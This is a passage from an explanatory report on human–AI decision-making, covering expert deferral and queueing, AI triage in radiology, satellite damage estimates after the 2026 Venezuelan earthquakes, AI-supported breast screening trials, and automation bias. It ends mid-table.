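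Choosing cases for the expert only by how uncertain the machine is can waste the expert's time. Suppose the machine is wrong 30 percent of the time both on blurred scans and on sharp scans from an unfamiliar scanner. The expert may be wrong on about 28 percent of the blurred scans, because they lack the necessary information, but on only 3 percent of the sharp ones. Giving the expert a hundred sharp scans would then prevent 27 errors, compared with two for a hundred blurred scans.

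The size of the possible loss also matters when choosing which cases to review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) criticises the common practice of sending posts for review when their predicted harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Suppose half the posts of one type do harm of 0.1 and the other half do 0.1 of good. Their average harm is zero, so they fall between the thresholds, but leaving them to the machine loses only 0.05 per post. In another type, 20 percent of posts do harm of 3 and the rest do 1 of good. These posts are beneficial on average, so the machine keeps them all, and the harmful ones cause a loss of 0.6 per post across the whole type. Reviewing a post of the second type therefore prevents twelve times as much loss on average, even though the type's average is further from the borderline.

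The experts' answers often become training data for the software. If the software never hands over a certain type of case, nobody finds out when it is wrong about that type. Lykouris and Weng therefore reserve some expert time for cases chosen mainly for what the software can learn from them. They allow only one such case in the queue at a time so that these cases don't crowd out other work.

In a related method, the machine narrows the options in every case and a person makes the final choice. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 1,600 people played a wildfire-fighting game. The machine scored every possible move, and players chose among those within a set margin of the best score. With a margin of zero, the machine in effect plays alone, while the widest margin allows any move. With a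 suitable margin, players did about 30 percent better than people without help and just over 2 percent better than the machine alone. With this method, people don't have to judge when to trust the machine, which they did poorly in the studies of advice. However, they can't choose a good move that the machine has ruled out, which could be a serious drawback in a real emergency.

### When experts have a queue

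The comparisons so far count a fixed penalty for each reading, but an expert who takes on one more case also delays all the later ones. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, according to Lykouris and Weng, or 4 million posts per reviewer per month. Even in a hospital where doctors read every scan, the order of reading can determine whether an urgent patient gets help in time.

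The delay rises steeply as experts approach full capacity. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and widely varying reading times, the average wait is u/(1 − u) times the average reading time, where u is the share of time the expert is busy. If an expert averages ten minutes per case and is busy 90 percent of the time, the average wait is 90 minutes. Just under 6 percent more cases would keep the expert busy 95 percent of the time and raise the average wait to 190 minutes.

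A machine can help without making any final decision if it moves flagged cases to the front of the queue. *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) models this arrangement in a radiology department. In the running example, if the expert is busy 90 percent of the time, standard queueing formulas give a wait of about 10 minutes for flagged cases and 100 for the others, instead of 90 for all cases. A real case waits 19 minutes on average. The expert still reads every case, including the 10 real ones that the machine missed, which wait about 10 minutes longer than before.

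How much this helps depends on how busy the expert is. If the expert is busy only half the time, the average wait is 10 minutes without the machine, and the wait for flagged cases falls by less than five minutes. A hospital that buys such software for a quiet department will gain little, even if the software is very accurate.

*A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) covers departments with several machines and diseases. These departments can put all flagged cases in one fast queue or rank them by disease, for example with a blocked brain artery ahead of bleeding around the brain. They must also decide whether a radiologist should interrupt the current case when a more urgent one arrives. In the paper's example, interrupting cuts the wait for flagged cases from 10 minutes to about one, but 11 out of 12 interruptions are for false alarms. The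 calculation assumes that the radiologist can resume the interrupted case without losing time or concentration.

When arrivals vary, a fixed threshold sends too many cases to experts at busy times and too few at quiet ones. Lykouris and Weng instead adjust the threshold to the number of posts waiting for review. In their model, the machine's decision to keep or remove a post takes effect at once and stands until a reviewer reverses it. A post goes to review only if leaving it to the machine would cause more loss than delaying the review of other posts. The rule estimates the loss from delay using the number of similar posts already waiting. If the machine or the reviewers work alone, the excess loss in the worst case grows at least in proportion to how long posts stay in view. Under the new rule, it grows only with the square root of that time, so posts that stay in view four times as long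 cause about twice the excess loss. The model assumes that reviewers are always right, so it overstates the benefit of sending posts to them.

Queues also change what the machine should predict. Triage software commonly names the most likely disease and then looks up how urgent that disease is. Simrita Singh, Itai Gurvich and Jan Van Mieghem compared this with software that ranks patients directly by how much harm waiting would do them. Kellogg Insight's *How a Different AI Approach Can Cut the Queue* (2026) reports that they sorted 112,120 chest x-rays into four queues, from critical to routine. Direct ranking reduced the total harm from waiting by more than 30 percent. The researchers also showed mathematically that the two methods do equally well only if the diagnosis is always right.

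A single diagnosis leaves out what else the patient might have. Suppose an x-ray indicates a 60 percent chance of bronchitis and a 40 percent chance of a collapsed lung, and each hour of waiting causes 1 unit of harm for bronchitis and 20 for a collapsed lung. The most likely diagnosis, bronchitis, would put the patient near the back of the queue, but the expected harm from waiting is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 8.6 units an hour. This patient should go ahead of one who certainly has a condition that causes 5 units of harm an hour.

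The 30 percent figure comes from a simulated department and depends on the urgency that the researchers, advised by clinicians, assigned to each condition. If all the conditions were about equally urgent, the order would hardly matter. Software that diagnoses first could probably recover much of the difference by passing on all its probabilities instead of only the most likely disease, if those probabilities were accurate.

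## What happened when fast estimates and expert analysis ran side by side?

In damage mapping and medical screening, experts have assessed the same cases as automated systems, so their answers can be compared. The record is unusually full for the Venezuelan earthquakes of 24 June 2026. The two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.2 and 7.5, struck 39 seconds apart, brought down apartment blocks along the coast north of Caracas and killed at least 4,930 people, according to the World Bank's *Global Rapid Post-Disaster Damage Estimation (GRADE) Report* (2026).

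### Three estimates of the cost

On 26 June, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2026) estimated the direct physical damage at $6.7 billion, with a range of $4.7 billion to $8.7 billion. The estimate left out infrastructure such as roads and power lines. It came from RAPIDA, a system that combines satellite images, models of the shaking and population data.

Using data up to 13 July, a World Bank team estimated a much higher total of $19.6 billion, published on 23 July (World Bank, 2026). The team also worked remotely, but corrected its model with engineers' surveys, residents' reports and data from local companies. The UN's disaster risk office (UNDRR) gave a third estimate, $37 billion, in its *Analytical estimate of damages caused by the June 24, 2026 earthquakes*.

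| Estimate | Buildings | Infrastructure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDP | $6.7 billion | left out | – |
| UNDRR | $24 billion | $13 billion | $37 billion |
| World Bank | $14.3 billion | $5.2 billion | $19.6 billion |

UNDP's fast estimate of $6.7 billion was less than half the World Bank's figure of $14.3 billion for buildings. If the World Bank is right, even the top of UNDP's range was far too low. Part of the gap may come from the contents of buildings, which the World Bank included. But a range that comes only from varying a model's inputs doesn't account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

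UNDRR's $24 billion is about 3 percent of the value of the buildings at risk, which puts that value at roughly $800 billion. The World Bank valued Venezuela's buildings and their contents at $932 billion and estimated that 1.5 percent of this was damaged. UNDRR's figure is therefore higher mainly because it estimated that a larger share was damaged. The gap is wider for infrastructure, where UNDRR estimated damage of 4 percent and the World Bank 1.1 percent. The World Bank's explanation is that most of the infrastructure was in less affected places and that this kind of shaking did more damage to buildings. Reports from the ground can reveal such a pattern, which a model based on other earthquakes may miss.

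Nobody knows yet which estimate is most accurate. The World Bank says its quick estimates have been about 90 percent accurate on average compared with longer assessments, but that is its own evaluation. Damage in Venezuela was also harder to estimate than usual, because official damage data were scarce and construction costs were rising by about 60 percent a year. UNDP's *The Power of Data* (2026) reports that the government has begun a full assessment of damage, losses and needs. That assessment is the natural standard for judging the earlier figures, but it will build on evidence UNDP has collected since the first day, so any agreement with UNDP's later estimates may partly be due to shared data.

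### Debris

UNDP also revised its estimate of the rubble. On 29 June, UNDP (2026) put it at 1.2 million tonnes, about three quarters from damaged buildings and the rest from household goods. By mid-July, UNDP had raised the figure to 2.1 million tonnes, based on sharper images and inspections on the ground.

The first figure covered only the hardest-hit parts of La Guaira, the coastal state north of Caracas. UNDP calls the second figure a refinement of the first but now uses it for national planning, so it may cover a larger area. The 75 percent increase is therefore not a reliable measure of the first estimate's error.

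At ten tonnes a lorry, clearing 1.2 million tonnes takes 120,000 loads and clearing 2.1 million takes 210,000. An agency that hired lorries based on the first estimate lost little, because it would have needed them anyway. Choosing a disposal site with room for only 1.2 million tonnes would be a more serious mistake, so the early figure was good enough for hiring lorries but not for choosing a site.

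### How many buildings were damaged?

Counts of damaged buildings differed far more than the costs did, by a factor of about 69. Corey Scher and Jamon Van Den Hoek used radar images taken the day after the earthquakes to estimate that about 58,870 buildings had probably been damaged or destroyed. The Free Press Journal compared this with the official figure from the president of the National Assembly, who said 855 buildings were damaged, including 189 that had collapsed completely.

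The official count was clearly incomplete. It had risen by only one building when the World Bank compiled its report, which also cites damage to more than 900 schools, a number higher than the official count for buildings of every kind.

The radar count could be too high or too low. Radar detects abrupt changes in the surface, so a landslide or rubble beside an intact house may look like damage to the house. Radar also misses a lot of damage. According to the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *2026 Venezuela earthquake*, a radar product by the same researchers detected no damage in Caracas. The World Bank, however, estimated $4.3 billion in damage in the capital district.

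Two other systems used ordinary satellite photographs. The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team, a charity whose volunteers map disaster areas, ran its own software, fAIr, on images from before and after the earthquakes. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab mapped part of the coast with a platform called HASTE. Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues describe the platform in *HASTE* (2026). An analyst first outlines some damaged and intact buildings in the new image. The software then trains a small model on these examples and applies it to the rest of the scene. Each round takes one to two hours.

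| Source | Buildings counted | Area | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar study | 58,870 | The affected region | Abrupt change in the surface |
| fAIr, all levels | 22,069 | Six towns and cities with 220,350 buildings | Minor damage or worse |
| fAIr, highest level | 821 | The same six | Destroyed |
| HASTE | 8,400 | 210 km² of coast with about 72,000 buildings | Damage visible from above |
| Authorities | 855 | Venezuela | Damaged, including 189 collapses |

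Most of these numbers cannot be compared. The 821 buildings that fAIr classed as destroyed correspond to the 189 collapses in the official figures, not to the official 855, even though 821 and 855 are close. fAIr flagged 22,069 buildings in total, but it classed 83 percent of them as having only minor damage, and leaving these out lowers the count to 3,660.

HASTE and fAIr produced the most similar estimates, in the three coastal towns that both covered, La Guaira, Catia La Mar and Caraballeda. fAIr flagged 14 percent of the buildings there as damaged. HASTE covered a somewhat larger area and flagged 12 percent of the buildings that clouds didn't hide. However, the two systems may not have flagged the same buildings, and excluding minor damage lowers fAIr's share to 3 percent.

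ACAPS, a group that analyses humanitarian crises, advises readers in *Pre-existing vulnerabilities, access constraints, and anticipated impact in earthquake-affected areas* (2026) to treat the satellite counts as a range and to trust them more where several sources agree. Treating the counts as a range is doubtful advice, because a range makes sense only if all the figures estimate the same quantity. Agreement between sources is a reason for more trust only if the sources make different mistakes. For example, two systems that view buildings from above will both miss a ground floor that has collapsed under an intact roof.

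All the sources agreed that La Guaira was the worst-affected state. The World Bank later reached the same conclusion, with 17 percent of the state's capital stock damaged compared with 2 percent in the capital district. So within about a week, the fast estimates had identified the place that most needed help, although nobody had a reliable total. The sources disagreed on whether the capital district or Carabobo came second. Even the World Bank's figures don't settle this, because the capital district lost more money but Carabobo lost a larger share of its buildings and infrastructure.

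### What the volunteers checked

The Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team merged the fAIr and Microsoft results on a grid of small cells and had volunteers check the flagged cells through an app called MapSwipe. It left out the radar results because people can't confirm them by eye. In four days, 600 volunteers took part, according to the team's *Role of GeoAI in Damage Assessment for Disaster Response*.

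Several volunteers looked at each cell and answered either "damaged" or "not sure". In the Humanitarian OpenStreetMap Team's *Validated damage areas*, a cell counts as confirmed if more than half of the volunteers chose "damaged", and otherwise stays uncertain. The team publishes the votes for each cell, but its account of the method doesn't include the overall share of cells confirmed.

Even that share would not be the predictive value of the flags. The volunteers had no way to answer "undamaged", so an intact building and a blurred image both count as uncertain. A cell can also contain several buildings, so confirming damage in the cell doesn't confirm it for each building. Because the volunteers saw only flagged cells, their votes provide no information about damage that both systems missed.

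Adding volunteers corrects only the mistakes they don't share, and they may share some because they all look at the same photograph. The team warns that many people can make the same mistake, and that remote checks need to be combined with field data.

Such warnings can get lost when others pass the map on. The International Charter Space and Major Disasters, through which space agencies share satellite images, lists the result on its page *Earthquake in Venezuela* (2026) as "AI generated, Human validated". A reader could easily take this to mean that someone had visited the buildings.

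### What accuracy means on a damage map

After a disaster, there is rarely time to check every building by hand. When Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the UN's satellite centre used AI to score more than 385,000 buildings. An annotator labels at most about 100 buildings an hour, so one person would have needed at least about 3,850 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. UNDP used maps based on the AI scores to estimate the debris within days instead of weeks.

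UN Global Pulse, which leads the project behind the software, reports similarity scores of 0.84 to 0.94 between the AI's maps and those made by analysts. The score is r², a squared correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It can be 1 even when the maps differ. Suppose analysts find 10, 20 and 40 damaged buildings in three districts and the AI finds 5, 10 and 20. The AI has missed half the damage in every district, but r² is exactly 1. A high score therefore suggests that the map can show where to send people first, but it doesn't show that the total is right, and the total matters just as much for estimating debris.

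The analysts' maps can also be wrong. They too come from satellite images, so neither map's apparent accuracy falls when it misses damage that is invisible from above.

Robinson and colleagues used more informative measures for HASTE in Jamaica, the share of damaged buildings it flagged and the share of its flags that were correct. In Black River, it flagged 96 percent of damaged buildings, and 82 percent of its flags were correct. In Montego Bay, the figures were 86 and 71 percent. In the parish of St. Elizabeth, where the images came from aircraft, it flagged only 76 percent of damaged buildings, but 91 percent of its flags were correct.

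These results exclude buildings hidden by clouds, which made up 65,000 of the 110,000 buildings in Black River. If the hidden buildings were damaged as often as the visible ones, HASTE found only about 39 percent of the damaged buildings there. It did mark the hidden ones as unknown, so a careful user would not mistake them for intact.

The predictive value also depends heavily on how badly Black River was hit. Robinson and colleagues estimate that 62 percent of the larger visible buildings were damaged. At that rate, a map could wrongly flag about a third of the intact buildings as damaged and still have a predictive value of 82 percent. In a town where only 5 percent of buildings were damaged, a map with the same error rates would have a predictive value of 13 percent.

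Most of these checks again used a person's reading of the image as the trusted answer. Two comparisons with conditions on the ground gave very different results. After a tornado in Rolling Fork, Mississippi, in 2023, an earlier version of the method identified 80 percent of the damaged buildings, with a predictive value of 86 percent. After the earthquakes in Turkey, also in 2023, outside researchers compared the lab's map with the actual condition of health facilities. The map identified only 43 percent of the damaged facilities, though it correctly classified 94 percent of the undamaged ones.

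The type of disaster may explain much of this difference. Wind tears off roofs, which a satellite can see, whereas an earthquake can crush the lower floors and leave the roof intact. Rubble that fell outside a building's outline also didn't count as damage to that building. The World Bank reports that many of the deaths in La Guaira occurred in apartment blocks whose floors had collapsed onto one another, so the Turkish figures are probably the better guide to Venezuela.

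Suppose they applied exactly to the Venezuelan coast, where HASTE flagged 8,400 of about 69,000 visible buildings. If p is the share that was really damaged, then

0.43p + 0.06(1 − p) = 8,400/69,000,

which gives a p of 17 percent, or about 11,500 damaged buildings. HASTE would have caught 4,950 of them, missed 6,550 and wrongly flagged 3,450 others. But if it had correctly cleared 90 percent of the intact buildings instead of 94 percent, the same 8,400 flags would imply only about 4,500 damaged buildings. An error rate measured on hospitals in another country is too uncertain to support a total for La Guaira, and a modest sample of local inspections would settle more than another satellite map.

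*Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response* (Manzini, Perali and Murphy, 2025) describes a system that used drone images, which are much sharper than satellite images, to assess 415 buildings after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in Florida. The computation took about 18 minutes, and one annotator would have needed about four hours. But the 18 minutes don't include the time it took to send the images to the research team over poor connections, or the time the researchers spent inspecting every result before they passed it on. The time saved was therefore less than the difference between the two figures, and nobody measured how much less.

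Before the hurricanes, the researchers had tested the system on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that were not in its training data. It sorted them into five classes with a macro F1 score of 0.554, compared with 0.175 for random guessing. A class's F1 score combines the share of its buildings that the system found with the share of the system's labels for that class that were correct, and the macro score is the average across classes. This score counts all errors equally, so the system may be better at separating ruined buildings from intact ones than its score implies. In the field, the building outlines often did not line up with the drone images, which lowered performance by at least 39 percent until someone adjusted the outlines by hand.

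Manzini and colleagues trained 91 disaster workers to use the system and were surprised that they asked only one question about accuracy. The workers mainly wanted results in a format that fitted their existing tools, and they cared about making decisions sooner and better. The researchers say they do not yet have meaningful data on whether the system helps workers do this.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

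In breast screening, researchers can follow up the people who were cleared. Some will develop symptoms before their next appointment, and doctors call the tumours they then find *interval cancers*. Readers missed some of these tumours on the earlier mammogram, and others grew afterwards. If a new way of reading mammograms misses more cancers than the old one, interval cancers should become more common.

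The Swedish MASAI trial compared two ways of reading mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Sweden. In the other, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10 and one read the rest, so the software never cleared a woman by itself. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious spots on the higher-risk images.

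*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds the interval cancers from two years of follow-up.

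| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

With AI, the radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. They recalled 83 more women, and 76 of these extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, so the number of false alarms hardly changed. A lower threshold for recall alone would have caused more false alarms, so the radiologists were evidently better at telling cancers from harmless spots with AI.

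The trial doesn't show which part of the arrangement led to the detection of more cancers. It may have been the marks on the images, the score, or the extra attention given to the riskiest tenth or so of mammograms. A clinic that only reduced the number of readings, without using the marks and scores, could not count on the same result.

The interval cancers matter most for safety, because most women in the AI group had only one reader. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided in advance to call the new arrangement no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20 percent or more. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the arrangement narrowly met that standard. That range also includes no difference and a small increase, so the result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers. There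 were 43 aggressive interval cancers with AI and 59 without, which is encouraging, but the numbers are small.

Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening had found, was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without. AI looks better on this measure than on interval cancers, which are those that turned up in the two years after screening. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. The two groups were alike at the start, so most of the other 65 were probably present in the group screened without AI too, but had not yet caused symptoms.

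Some of those cancers will be larger and harder to treat by the time someone finds them, and AI would have helped these women. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them leads to needless treatment. Doctors call this *overdiagnosis*, and it raises the measured sensitivity without helping anyone. The next screening round can help to distinguish the two. If AI mostly found growing tumours earlier, radiologists should then find fewer cancers in the AI group than in the other. Finding out whether fewer women die would take a much larger or longer trial.

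### AI in routine screening

The German PRAIM study examined how AI performed when radiologists could choose whether to use it. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and for 260,739 women at least one of them used the AI software.

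The software labelled more than half of the mammograms as normal, so that the radiologist could get through them quickly. If the radiologist judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert suggested a second look. This keeps some of the independence of a parallel arrangement, because the radiologist forms a view before the alert appears.

The safety net triggered for 3,959 women. The radiologists accepted its suggestion for 1,077 of them, of whom 204 had cancer. That is a high rate for mammograms that a trained reader had just judged normal, though the second radiologist would have caught some of these cancers anyway. The radiologists dismissed the alerts for the other 2,882 women, and the study can't show how many of them had cancer unless someone follows them up.

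Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimated the increase at 17.6 percent, with a confidence interval from 5.7 to 30.8 percent. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

Because the radiologists chose when to use the software, the groups might have differed even without it. More thorough radiologists might have used it more often, or radiologists might have turned to it for certain kinds of image. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for who read the mammogram and how suspicious the software rated it, which removes the most obvious differences, but others may remain. The 2025 publication also has no data on interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, so it cannot show whether the "normal" label led radiologists to miss more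 cancers.

PRAIM is therefore weaker evidence than MASAI that AI causes the improvement, but it covers four times as many women, in ordinary practice and with different software. Both studies found more cancers without a large increase in false alarms, which makes it less likely that the Swedish result depended on one product or a few motivated clinics.

### Does flagging urgent scans speed up the diagnosis?

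In emergency radiology, software can check head scans for bleeding in the brain and alert the radiologist to urgent ones. The natural measure of its success is how quickly a patient with bleeding gets a diagnosis.

Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues (2018) report in *Advanced machine learning in action* that, over three months, their software examined 347 head scans that doctors had ordered as routine. It moved 94 of them to urgent, and radiologists confirmed bleeding in 60 of these. The median time to diagnosis fell from 512 minutes to 19.

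*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage on Noncontrast Head CT Examinations* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) compared 9,954 scans from one hospital, taken before and after its radiologists began receiving AI alerts. Scans with bleeding took an average of 147 minutes to report before the alerts and 150 minutes afterwards, a difference that was not statistically significant. The alerts did not make the radiologists more accurate either.

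The two results fit what queueing theory predicts. The routine scans in the first study would have waited more than eight hours, so there was a lot of time to save. About one in five scans in the second study showed bleeding, which suggests that many of the patients were already urgent, and an alert can't move a scan far forward if it is already near the front. How the software reports its result may also matter, since reordering the list takes effect even if the radiologist ignores pop-up messages. Neither study assigned patients at random, so other changes in the departments may have affected the results.

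### What the mapping evidence lacks

A damage map raises the same two questions as the scans: how often it is wrong, and whether people who have it do better than people who don't. The breast screening studies address both, at least in part. Most of the mapping reports address only the first, usually by comparing one reading of an image with another.

Finding out whether a building was damaged should be easier than finding out whether a woman had a hidden tumour, which can mean waiting two years. Engineers will visit many of the buildings in La Guaira within months to decide which ones families can return to, and UNDP is building a system that can record a damage category and inspection status for each structure. If the agencies keep the June 2026 maps unchanged and match them with these inspections, they can calculate how many damaged buildings each map identified and how many it missed.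 They would have to include buildings that no map flagged, and allow for inspectors' tendency to go first to areas the maps flagged.

It is harder to establish whether the maps helped. UNDP credits its early figures with winning the government's trust and giving everyone in the response the same picture of the situation. This may well be true, but there is no comparable response without the figures. Randomly withholding a map from a devastated town would be hard to defend. Agencies could instead draw lots to decide which districts to map first when they can't map them all at once and several seem equally urgent. They could then compare how long teams take to reach the first badly damaged buildings in each district. Even a small trial like this would test whether the map lets disaster workers decide sooner and better, which is what the workers in Florida wanted to know.

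## Does seeing the machine's estimate first change the expert's judgement?

Many of the radiologists and volunteers in these comparisons saw the machine's answer while they were still forming their own. This tends to pull an expert's judgement towards the machine's, whether the machine is right or wrong. The expert may start from the machine's answer and adjust it too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. A radiologist who would have put the chance of a tumour at 30 percent, but settles on 60 after seeing the software's 70, is probably anchored. The expert may also search less because an answer already exists, which is a form of automation bias. For example, a radiologist may skip a corner of the scan because the software marked nothing there.

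Researchers often measure the pull of advice by asking for an estimate before and after people see it, and calculating

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(machine's estimate − first estimate).

If a pathologist estimates 40, sees the software's estimate of 60 and changes their answer to 50, they have moved halfway to the software's estimate and so given it a weight of 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people gave advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, and a study in which general practitioners gave an AI's estimates of cancer risk a weight of 0.54.

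Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. The experts first worked alone, then judged the images again after a two-week break with an AI's estimates on the screen. Their accuracy improved overall, and the AI's figure had nearly as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's own earlier one. The researchers put the rate at which wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate at about 7 percent, compared with 6 to 11 percent in other medical fields. Some of these reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people who judge the same image twice often give different answers. The experiment had no group that worked alone both times, which would have shown how many.

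An expert may be right to give the machine's estimate a large weight, but nobody can tell without knowing how accurate both of them are. Suppose the pathologist's errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the software's have one of 5, and the two are independent. The best weight for the software is then 10²/(10² + 5²), or 0.8, which reduces the standard deviation of the final estimate to 4.5. A weight of 0.5 gives 5.6, which is worse than the software alone. If the software's standard deviation were 20, the best weight would be 0.2, and a weight of 0.5 would make the pathologist less accurate than she is alone.

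The machine's influence on the expert does more damage when an organisation treats the expert's answer as a second opinion. If the expert has already given the machine's estimate half the weight and the organisation then averages the two answers, the machine's estimate gets three quarters of the weight. If the two were equally accurate and independent before the expert saw the machine's estimate, the expert's errors now have a correlation of 0.71 with the machine's, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than it looks.

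### Answering before seeing the advice

One remedy is to ask the expert for an answer before showing the machine's. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. Each examined X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight first gave a provisional diagnosis, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own.

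The radiologists who saw the AI's answers at once agreed with them on 91 percent of findings, and those who committed to their own answers first agreed on 89 percent. The overall gap is small because most findings were absent and easy to agree on. When the AI flagged a finding, 71 percent of the diagnoses in the first group included it, compared with 65 percent in the second.

The clearest evidence comes from the red triangle the software placed on a finding once its confidence reached 60 percent. Radiologists who saw the AI's answers at once reported 20 percent of the findings just below that threshold and 48 percent of those just above it, an increase of 28 points. Among radiologists who gave their own answers first, the share rose from 25 to 40 percent, an increase of 15 points. They hardly ever changed their answers after seeing the triangle, so most of their increase must come from the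 findings themselves, which were probably a little clearer above the threshold. The 13-point difference between the two increases is a fair estimate of how much the triangle influenced the first group.

Seeing the AI's output first had much less influence on findings that needed immediate care. Radiologists reported flagged critical findings 67 percent of the time if they saw the output at once and 65 percent if they had first committed to their own judgement. For non-critical findings, the figures were 76 and 65 percent. People may examine the dangerous possibilities for themselves and rely on the software for the rest, though Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the results.

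Committing first did not seem to take longer. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But individual speeds varied so much that the study could easily have missed a difference of a minute.

The radiologists who committed to an answer first also made little use of the advice. They changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, and revised only about 5 percent of those that conflicted with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues point to earlier research in which people found it hard to reverse a decision, and regretted reversals more even when the outcome was better. Reopening a finished case also takes effort. Radiologists in the German breast screening study accepted a larger share of the advice, about 27 percent of the alerts that appeared after their own reading, perhaps because the software raised an alert only when it rated a scan highly suspicious.

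Because of this reluctance, good advice goes unused. The AI alone was right on 94 percent of findings, compared with 91 percent for radiologists who saw its answers at once and 90 percent for those who committed to their own answers first. Reporting every dog as healthy would have scored 93 percent, so overall accuracy is a poor measure here. On the findings where radiologists disagree least, those who saw the AI's answers at once were right 96 percent of the time when the AI was right and 62 percent when it was wrong. For those who committed first, the figures were 94 and 66 percent.

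Seeing the advice at once therefore gained two points when the AI was right and lost four when it was wrong. On these figures, showing the advice at once is better if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. With an AI that is right 94 percent of the time, the gain is about 1.6 points, but the study had only 19 participants, so the true gain could be zero. An organisation that wants both an independent judgement and the AI's advice can have the first expert commit to an answer without seeing the advice and have someone else settle disagreements, as in the tie-breaker rule.

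### When the software withholds its answer

In *selective prediction*, the software shows only the answers that are likely to help and leaves the other decisions to the expert. The calculations for learning to defer assumed that experts who take over a case do as well as they would without the machine. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states.

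The clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease. Each has its own treatment, and a patient may have several of them or none. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For these six, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw only some, and in place of the rest they saw a message that the model was deferring to the clinician.

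The table covers only the predictions that the software was set to withhold, about 89 percent of which were wrong. The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals.

| | Clinician alone | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

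Clinicians' accuracy fell by 12 points when they saw predictions that were mostly wrong, and withholding those predictions recovered five of those points. Withholding them also brought needless treatment back to its original level, but clinicians still missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the predictions. The intervals overlap because they include large differences between patients and clinicians. The statistical model accounts for these differences when comparing the conditions, and the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

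Clinicians may have read the missing prediction as a negative result. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and nothing for pneumonia, a clinician might treat the heart failure, feel that the case is explained, and give no antibiotics. In most warning systems, such as smoke detectors, silence does mean there is nothing to report. The participants had to tick a box confirming that a withheld prediction could go either way, but this evidently didn't prevent the confusion. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the conditions on display come to mind more easily than the hidden ones.

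Tiredness may have contributed to the missed treatments in both groups, because the patients without AI always came first. But clinicians who had never used such software missed 13 points more when it gave no predictions, compared with only two points more among those who had used it. Tiredness alone is unlikely to explain that difference. The clinicians who had used such software were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with it may not be what protected them.

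Selective prediction would probably help less in practice than it did here. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, but real software has to estimate which of its predictions are wrong. It will show some wrong predictions and withhold more of the correct ones, and clinicians can misread the absence of a prediction each time. An undertreated infection can do more harm than an unneeded course of antibiotics, so for a hospital, the harm from extra missed diagnoses could outweigh the benefit of fewer false alarms.

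### Advice under time pressure

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) varied when people saw the AI's advice and how much time pressure they were under. Members of the public played doctors who used sets of logical rules to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI alone averaged 0.70. Some participants had no AI, some saw its recommendation at once, and others saw it only after giving their own first answer. Another group got a random mix of the three.

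In the first experiment, 159 people worked in blocks with and without timers on the screen. The last column of the table shows the average score divided by the average time.

| | Score per puzzle | Seconds per puzzle | Score per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
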